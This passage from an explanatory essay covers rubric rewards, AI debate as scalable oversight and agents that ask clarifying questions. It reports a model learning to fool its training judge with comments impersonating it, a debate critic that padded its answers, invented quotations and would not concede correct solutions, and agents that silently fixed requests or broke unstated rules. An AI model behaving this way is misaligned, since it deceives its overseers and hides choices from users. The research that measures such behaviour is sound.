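Dropping criteria slowed the decline after the peak but did not prevent it. A developer who can run the stronger judge occasionally would do better to stop at the peak, even without dropping any criteria. Dropping criteria is more useful to someone who cannot tell where the peak is. Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower average than dropping none.

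The gain in science is large, but the gains in medicine may be due to chance, because most results come from only one training run each. The study's largest medical gain was for the model with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 23.2% with all the criteria and 26.2% with about half of them dropped. A second run with about half dropped averaged 23.1%.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and the program drops each with 50% probability, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

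Dropping criteria from a rubric does not add any that it lacks. The experiment can show that the model exploited the training judge less, but not whether its replies improved in ways the rubrics leave out, because the stronger judge also graded against rubrics.

### What a list can and cannot hold

Mistakes are easier to find and correct in a rubric than in a reward model that returns a single number. A physician who thinks the warfarin rubric penalizes waiting too harshly can find the −8 and argue for changing it. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort more than 53,000 mistaken credits by type only because the judge had given a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. With a single number, they could have seen that something was wrong, but finding out what would have been much harder.

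The objection is that no list can contain everything that matters. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some true standard has no correlation with the rubric's score. That standard may be one that no patient or physician holds, so the proof is less damaging than it sounds. The more serious difficulty is practical, because physicians can list most of what a good reply about warfarin should include, but not every false or irrelevant thing that a reply might add.

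Some systems add new penalties during training, as the model finds ways to exploit the rubric. This helps with exploits that a person or program has noticed. A broader remedy is to add a criterion such as "contains a false medical statement", worth −10 points. This would lower the long reply about warfarin to 20/30, the same score as the short one, and a larger penalty would put it below the short one. But applying this criterion would require knowing that skipping one dose does not make the father safe, and the physicians' criteria were useful largely because the judge could apply them without such knowledge.

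## Questions the judge cannot check alone: experiments with debate

A judge who knows little about warfarin could still penalise a false claim about it if someone pointed it out and gave a reason the judge could check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed getting that help from a second AI model, which is rewarded for exposing faults in what the first model has written.

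In the best-known experiments on debate, a judge answers a question about a science-fiction story without reading it. Two models that have read the story argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. The researchers know the right answer but use it only to score the judge's choice.

### Why researchers hide an answer they already have

Debate is meant for questions that nobody can mark, but researchers test it on questions with known answers so they can tell whether the judge was right. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods, such as debate, that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for such methods. To recreate this difficulty, researchers withhold something the judge would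 need and count how often the judge still gets the answer right.

Withholding a story from the judge makes the debaters better informed than the judge, but not smarter. Irving and colleagues, who described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", suggested it because the AI systems of 2018 were worse than people at most tasks. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, simpler test in which people answered hard questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. People with the chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it.

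### The rules of the game

The 2018 proposal has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

After training, the model can simply answer questions without a debate.

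Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each debater raises only the point that matters most at that moment. A debate can therefore be short even when a full comparison would be very long.

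The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every statement, while an honest opponent needs to disprove only one. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether the claim holds in a given setting.

The claim extends an older assumption that judging an output is easier than producing it. People who could not program a backflip could still recognise one. But a long report may contain a mistake too subtle for its reader to notice. A critic can point out the mistake, but the criticism may also be wrong, so another critic has to check it. A debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point the judge can decide.

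### Finding a false count in four steps

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. One of their examples is counting prime numbers, where the judge can check whether a single number is prime but does not have time to check every number.

Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total, and says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure. Alice splits the three into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the first figure. She then claims that one of those two primes is 9 or 10 and the other is 11 or 12. Bob disputes the first claim, so Alice has to name the prime, and she says 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses.

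Finding the lie among 16 numbers took four halvings. Among a trillion, it would take 40, and the judge would still need only some addition and one check.

The judge in the theorem is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one model shows it an answer with evidence, it can also confirm answers to problems in NP, such as finding the factors of a large number. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who should win a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

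The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and worry that human judges might believe whatever they want to hear.

They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if it did not have to.

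### Reducing a story to one sentence

Suppose the question is whether the pilot in a story knew that his cargo was alive. The "no" debater quotes the sentence "He had never opened the hold." The "yes" debater answers that the pilot didn't need to, and quotes "He had heard it breathing since Tuesday." The "no" debater replies that "it" is the ship's air pump, which wheezes in an earlier scene. They now disagree only about what "it" refers to. The "yes" debater quotes the sentence just before the one about breathing, "Something in the hold was asleep", and the judge can decide without reading anything else.

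All the quotations in this invented debate are genuine, including the misleading one. A judge who heard only the "no" debater would have had little reason to doubt that quotation.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates of this kind on questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long stories. Each question came with two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. A program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only those quotations. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, while the judge questions it.

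| Help the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between that score and guessing.

Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments for the debaters, but less accurate when they did so for consultants. This matters because training favours whatever persuades the judge. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference.

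Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation checker, the debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story. Their debaters had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, so they may have been unusually bad at lying.

### When the judge can see everything

The gains on stories could come from better reasoning by the judge or from the quotations the debaters supplied. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, distinguished these explanations by testing debate on nine tasks. In three, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters, whose only advantage was being stronger models.

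Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak baseline. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Compared with judges who answered alone, debate helped on the tasks with a hidden text, except for the weakest judge. On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, it helped one judge (GPT-3.5), made no clear difference to another and made the weakest one worse. Where there was a hidden text, giving it to the judge worked better than a debate about it. Much of the early success therefore came from passing on information the judge lacked.

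Forcing the model to lie also makes consultancy unrealistic, so Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed a consultant about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the model, judges noticed wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones slightly less often.

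In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found larger gains with newer models and no information hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

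In those two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as the general cause, but it is plausible. Even if judging a solution is easier than producing one, it may still be too hard for the judge, who then needs a critic that judges better and gives reasons the judge can test. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique would have worked just as well with less work.

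### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have views, unlike the stories in QuALITY. The 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half sceptical, assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy did the most harm to mainstream judges, who abandoned a correct answer in 60% of the sessions where the consultant argued against it.

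*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges, which tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant. The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group began below chance and had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be luck.

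When groups of judges voted after reading a debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy beyond what the debate had achieved.

Weaker AI models made less reliable judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could improve their accuracy only slightly but could lower it much more if they believed the wrong side.

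Style can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches with jargon, padding, fallacies or an emphasis on first impressions. Among 369 people, the rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training debaters would select rhetoric in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever wins.

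An honest debater can respond to an opponent's rhetoric, which nobody does in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models arguing for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure of the answer, as people who need help judging a question usually are. If true claims are no more persuasive than false ones when one model speaks alone, any advantage they have in a debate must come from having an opponent.

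### Training against a critic

The earlier experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

With no critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues.

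In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which scored when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training with the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy then stayed near its peak, so a developer without an answer key would not need to know when to stop training.

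The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. In one version it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but because it was rewarded for winning, it rarely conceded by late in training.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly. The same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, but that ability did not make it good at convincing the judge.

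### A flaw that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was false because the theorem assumed he had unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, in which they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

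Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 90. She therefore splits the numbers from 2 to 89 into nine ranges (2–9, 10–19 and so on) and claims that none contains a factor. Her claim about 80–89 is false, because 8,051 = 83 × 97, and with numbers this small Bob soon finds the mistake. With a number of several hundred digits he could not. Both debaters could use fast tests to learn that the number is not prime, but these tests do not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Bob would know that one of Alice's claims was false without knowing which. If he challenged a true one, the judge would see his objection fail.

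A claim such as "83 is a factor" is easier to judge than to produce, since checking it takes one division, but judging "there is no factor in this range" is no easier than producing it, because the judge also has to search the range.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that this written-out version can easily be too long for any AI system to produce.

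### Putting a probability on each claim

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. Instead, he estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice must then pick one subclaim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last round.

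Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says one of these figures is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that the figure is too high also yields zero on average. She could gain by pointing out the false subclaim, but that would expose the flaw in her own argument. Bob, who knows that one subclaim must be false, can rate her conclusion as almost certainly false.

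But a correct argument can look the same to Bob. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them, a 10% doubt about each could still add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

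Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Overturning two of the eight would remove the majority. If two of the eight, chosen at random, were always wrong, each would be wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion would always fail, so ρ is 4. For the chain of ten necessary steps, ρ is 10. Conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence tend to be stable, but a long proof may not be, because it needs every step.

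If Alice's only arguments are unstable, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then errs by rejecting true claims instead of accepting false ones. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, q. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the six authors found and corrected.

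### Where no answer is hidden

Hidden-answer experiments are most informative about questions that have an answer nobody has found, such as whether a program contains a fault. Debate may help with these questions if the debaters can find evidence that the judge can check. The results on mathematics and code support this better than the results on stories, because the judge in the mathematics and code experiments lacked skill rather than access to a text. The main doubt is whether people could still follow debaters much more capable than themselves, which experiments with a slightly weaker judge cannot settle.

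The experiments are much less informative about questions with no settled answer. In the holiday example, someone can look up the delivery time of a passport, just as they can look up a quotation from the story, but they can't look up whether this traveller would be happier somewhere warm or somewhere empty. A debater can correct the traveller's mistakes about Bali and Alaska, which would be valuable for many decisions. But if the traveller has no firm preference, there may be no lie to refute, and the more persuasive debater may create the preference it then appeals to. An accuracy score would not reveal this. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell flattering or plausible arguments from sound ones on subjective questions, and they call transfer to tasks without checkable answers the most critical open question.

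Irving and colleagues allowed a debater to argue that a question cannot be answered with confidence, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. They wanted judges to reward this argument only when the debater could justify it, because a judge who accepted it too easily would never get an answer.

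## Requests whose author has not settled the goal: dialogue

The traveller deciding between Bali and Alaska might find out what she wants by talking it over. *Conversational Agents for Complex Collaborative Tasks* (Allen, Galescu and colleagues, 2020) describes a user doing this with a computer. The user asks for an analysis of food insecurity in Sudan next year. The system suggests looking at child malnourishment, the user agrees, and the system estimates that 39% of children are malnourished. When the user asks about an El Niño year, the system reports that the percentage would increase by 5%. The user then asks what would happen if the planting date changed, and the system runs simulations and finds that planting a week earlier than usual would be best.

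The request for a forecast ended in advice for farmers, and dialogue may have helped in several ways. The user may have meant child malnourishment all along, so the system's question recovered a goal the user already had. Or the user may not have noticed that "food insecurity" could also refer to high prices or failed harvests, and the question resolved that ambiguity. The user may also not have thought of looking for a remedy until the El Niño forecast came back, so the conversation helped to form a new goal. The transcript is consistent with all three explanations. Nobody clarified whether a 5% increase on 39% meant 44% or 41%.

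Many dialogue systems only try to recover a goal the user already has. A bus information system, for example, has blanks for the origin, destination, date and time, and asks questions until they are filled. Allen and colleagues argue that this is not enough for complex problems, where people often outline a goal vaguely and revise it as they work.

### Assistance games

The standard mathematical account of recovery is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) writes their shared reward as

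R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

Here, s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is the person's goal. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities whenever the person acts. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The robot has a reason to ask questions, and to stop when the person objects, because an objection is evidence about θ.

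The revision uses Bayes' rule. If the person says u, the new probability of a goal g is

P(g | u) = P(u | g) P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) P(g′),

where the sum runs over every goal g′ on the robot's list. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, give the example of a shopper who says "I'd like something sweet" to an assistant that is considering cocoa and noodles. Suppose the assistant thinks both equally likely at first. If someone who wants cocoa would say this 20% of the time, and someone who wants noodles 1% of the time, the probability of cocoa rises to 0.20/0.21, or 95%. Ma and colleagues obtain these likelihoods by having a language model play a person with each goal.

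The result depends on how people talk as well as what they want. A shopper who says "that sounds lovely" to every suggestion gives the assistant no information, and an assistant that takes the remark literally will learn the wrong goal.

Most early experiments used only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduced a Minecraft game with about 10⁴⁰⁰, in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. Houses have enough structure that the assistant can guess much of the plan from what the player has already built. However, the player still has a complete plan from the start.

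### What a question is worth

Suppose a user asks an assistant on a Wednesday to book a table for "next Friday". The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that this means the Friday two days away (reading A) and a 30% chance that it means the Friday after (reading B). The right booking is worth +10 to the user and the wrong one −10. A question costs 1, because it interrupts the user. The two options are worth

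- acting at once on reading A: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4;
- asking first: 10 − 1 = 9.

If the assistant gives the likelier reading a probability p, acting on it is worth 20p − 10 and asking is still worth 9, so asking is better until p reaches 95%. The threshold rises with the harm from a wrong booking. If a wrong booking were worth −100 to the user instead of −10, the threshold would be 99.1%.

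This calculation assumes that the user knows the answer and gives it truthfully. If the user gives the wrong date 10% of the time, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7, which is still better than 4.

It also assumes that the list of goals is complete. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user means some third date, which leaves 56% for A and 24% for B. Acting on A is now worth only 1.2. If the assistant asks "this Friday or the one after?" and the user picks one of them even if they mean the third date, the assistant gets the right date 80% of the time, and asking is worth 5. An assistant that hadn't thought of a third date would still expect 9. Asking "which date?" would be worth 9 if the user has a date in mind, so an open question is then safer when the list may be incomplete.

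*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds this trade-off into a benchmark. A model earns 1 point for working out what a simulated user means, and loses points for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning in 74% of conversations but scored −4.24, while GPT-4.1 found it in 79% and scored 0.66. K2-Think V2 took about four turns per conversation and GPT-4.1 took one, but most of K2-Think V2's penalty was for length, since each of its turns incurred about 12 times the penalty of GPT-4.1's. The size of the penalty for a question is a value judgement, and a user might set it quite differently. Ta and colleagues accept that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

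Asking users questions helped little in a test of three models on ambiguous product searches. The best model scored barely higher than the best strategy of recommending something immediately, and the other two scored lower.

### Goals that are not on the list

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to "vanilla cake for 12", adds "no dairy" after a question from the assistant, and later names particular brands. A standard assistance game cannot represent this because it has one fixed goal from a list the designer wrote beforehand, and nobody could list every basket of groceries a shopper might want.

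Their open-universe assistance game replaces the single θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. Exact calculation is impossible with so many possible sets, so they use a language model for each step:

1. After each exchange, the model proposes new sets of goals and drops unlikely ones.
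2. It compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is likelier, given the conversation. The likelier set gains two win points and the other gains two loss points, with separate rules for ties.
3. A set with α win points and β loss points gets an estimated success rate of α/(α + β).
4. The assistant acts on sets whose estimate is high and whose variance is low. It may ask about the others.

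The variance can be misleading. A set with 8 win points and 2 loss points has an estimate of 0.8 and a variance of 0.015. With 80 and 20, the estimate is the same but the variance is 0.0016. All the extra points could come from the model's judgements of a single conversation, so the assistant could become much more confident without hearing anything new from the shopper.

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* also describes a way to detect when the list of goals is incomplete. The model simulates one additional person, who has no stated goal. If the shopper says "I'd like something refreshing", this person is more likely to say that than someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so the assistant looks for new goals to add.

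According to *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, an abstract of the same project, both human and model judges found that the method did better than an assistant that did not track goals explicitly. However, the shoppers in these tests were language models with written profiles, so they already had the preferences the assistant was trying to discover.

### Interviewing people

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model interview real people. It asked them, for example, what they liked to read, or when it might be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. A model then used each interview to predict that person's decisions about new cases. The interviews often led to better predictions than instructions people had written or examples they had labelled. People also found that the interviews took less effort, and reported that the questions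 raised considerations they had not anticipated.

This design has an advantage over a test with an invented shopper, because the standard is the person's own judgement. But given the finding about new considerations, the interview may have partly produced the opinions it was then used to predict. For example, someone who had never thought about whether the baker is poor may have formed a view on it during the interview.

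An assistant that waits for a complete request will often not get one, because many people find it hard to write instructions. *Conversations in Space* (2026) cites research in which people without expertise struggled to state their goals precisely to a language model and had no systematic way to judge its output.

### How often agents ask

Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure whether AI agents ask for information they need. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. A typical request is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find the restaurant in the user's history but has to ask for the time and the number of people. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required actions but got only 48% of the tasks completely right. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user could supply, and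 the other agents asked for fewer. Sometimes an agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed it. At other times it didn't notice that there was a decision to make, as when it booked a return flight on the dates the app had already filled in.

Ning and colleagues then told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. The counts in this table follow from the percentages they report.

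| Claude Sonnet 5 | Asks if it chooses to | Looks for gaps first |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary details it asked about | 29 of 113 | 96 of 113 |
| Unnecessary requests | 19 | 130 |
| Tasks completely right | 51 of 130 | 70 of 130 |

The agent made 178 more requests for information and got 19 more tasks right. With the payoffs from the restaurant example, each additional success adds 20 and each request subtracts 1, so the user gains 380 and loses 178. The extra requests would stop being worthwhile if each subtracted more than about 2.1. However, Ning and colleagues chose many of the missing details to differ from the app's default settings, so guessing fails more often in these tasks than it might in ordinary life.

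Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, found no such benefit. They tested nine agents on 74 web tasks. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who made the requests in their own words. Of the agents' 609 questions, only 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant. When the experimenters required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on these requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

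Requiring the agent to ask the user a question lowered its score from 58% to 47% on tasks where it had to do something, such as book a stay, and already had complete instructions. Five of these tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In all five failures, the simulated user's answer added a requirement that was not in the instructions, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent followed it.

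The two benchmarks therefore differ in how well they meet the assumption that answers are truthful. In a check of iPrefBench's simulated user, 96.6% of answers kept to the user's profile and to what the agent had asked. In the main experiment of PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that the task did not contain. A real person who has not thought about which year they mean may also name one when asked.

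Agents seem more likely to ask questions when missing or unclear information stops them from working than when it only makes their work wrong. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the rules in 48 tasks and tested 20 combinations of models and harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Nobody answered the agents' questions, so they estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

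By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal, but only from 0% to 3.2% on tasks with missing rules. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing rules, nearly always by doing something that the unstated rules prohibited. A person in a new job would probably ask before opening a colleague's confidential files, even if nobody had mentioned a rule against it.

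How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Developers may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without training a new model.

Asking is also of little use if the model cannot use the reply. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small, older models on conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, they correctly chose to ask in about 70% of cases. But even then, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time, in some cases because the model had asked about the wrong thing.

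### When an agent repairs a request in silence

A question can alert a user to an ambiguity they had not noticed. *SciConvBench* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this in computational science with 1,142 requests that omit necessary details or contain contradictions. For example, a request to simulate fluid flow around a cylinder might omit the Reynolds number, which determines whether the flow is smooth or turbulent. An agent that picks a plausible value can produce a plausible simulation of a flow the user did not intend.

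According to the paper, GPT-5.2 was the best model at finding missing details and resolved 52.7% of those cases by asking. In fluid mechanics the best score was only 29.8%. The models did worst on choices of numerical method, which users may be especially likely to overlook.

Sometimes a model wrote a correct final specification without clarifying every problem with the user. These silent repairs made up an average of 8.2 percentage points of the success rate on requests with missing details and 14.7 points on requests with contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly repaired 31.5% of the contradictory requests about differential equations, but it never fully clarified the contradictions with the user in those cases.

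A test of only the final specification would count these as successes. The user got the right specification but may not know that the agent made a choice, and so cannot check it, report it in a paper or make it differently next time. The calculation in the restaurant example also gives no credit for what the user learns from being asked. A lucky guess is worth 10, and a question followed by the right booking is worth 9.

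### A goal that existed before the conversation

In most of these benchmarks, the designers start with a complete request and remove or alter part of it. A simulated user who knows the complete version then answers the agent's questions, and the designers score the result against that version. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can recover a goal and notice ambiguities the designers planted, but it cannot show whether an agent helps people form a goal, because the goal was set before the conversation started.

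Suppose the hidden goal is g, but a real person would come to prefer g′ after seeing some options. For that person, V measures how well the result fits g′, but the benchmark's J still measures its fit to g, so an agent that helped the person discover g′ would lose points. Something similar happened in one of Li and colleagues' tasks. The original instruction named three businesses, but the simulated user, playing an older person, asked for a nearby gym instead. Kimi K3 found one and the user was satisfied, but the result failed every requirement.

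The plan also cannot detect manipulation. Because the simulated user never gives up g, an agent that steers people towards whatever is easiest to deliver could score as well as one that does not.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, came closer to testing how goals form. They describe a user who wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but cannot say what that means. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained. An assistant that only asked "what kind of tone?" would not have learned this, because the user could not yet have answered.

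The simulated user has a tree of requirements that run from general to specific, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat". At first the user can mention only the general ones. If the assistant shows a poem about a cat, or asks directly about cats, the user discovers that requirement and can mention it from then on. Seeing several unsuitable animals can also help the user narrow down what they want. In training, the assistant earns a point for each requirement the user discovers and loses up to a point if its reply is too long.

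Kim and colleagues found that telling a model to help users discover their intentions helped or hurt depending on how the model responded. In a drawing task, Llama 3.1 mostly asked questions, and the share of requirements discovered fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. In creative writing, Qwen3 offered concrete options, and the share rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The advantage of concrete options agrees with what architects know about showing clients sketches. But it also follows partly from the simulation's rules, which prevent the simulated user from answering an open question about a preference they have not yet discovered.

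A language model built each simulated user's tree of preferences by listing the features of an existing story, article or drawing, such as a cat, and then making them more general. The assistant could therefore only uncover latent preferences that the simulated user already had. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how people discover preferences, not how they construct them. They also assume that a user never abandons a requirement, whereas real people often change their minds.

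### Testing with real people

Kim and colleagues also had 75 crowdworkers complete writing tasks. Those who used the trained model were more satisfied and finished sooner, and some said it seemed to anticipate what they wanted. This is better evidence than a simulation, because these people had no hidden tree. But satisfaction at the end of a session has the same weakness as the clicks OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. A writer may be satisfied because the assistant helped them find the essay they wanted, or because it led them to settle quickly for one that was easy to write.

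Simulated users also differ from people in ways that affect how much there is to clarify. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which 451 people replaced the simulated users in an established benchmark. The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the people, and their opening requests were more complete. In Li and colleagues' own benchmark, two human raters matched the simulated user's satisfaction score exactly only about 37% of the time, although they were usually within one point.

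To study how goals form, researchers could ask people what they want before a conversation with the assistant, immediately afterwards and again a few weeks later. A comparison group would spend the same time thinking about the task alone or looking at a random set of examples. If the people who talked to the assistant changed their minds more often but were happier with the result weeks later, that would be fairly good evidence that the conversation had helped. This study would cost far more than a simulation, but nobody would need to know the right goal in advance.

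### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have found that people sometimes do not have a preference until someone asks for it, and that the way of asking then affects the answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this with gambles in 1971. One well-known pair from this research is

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1;
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

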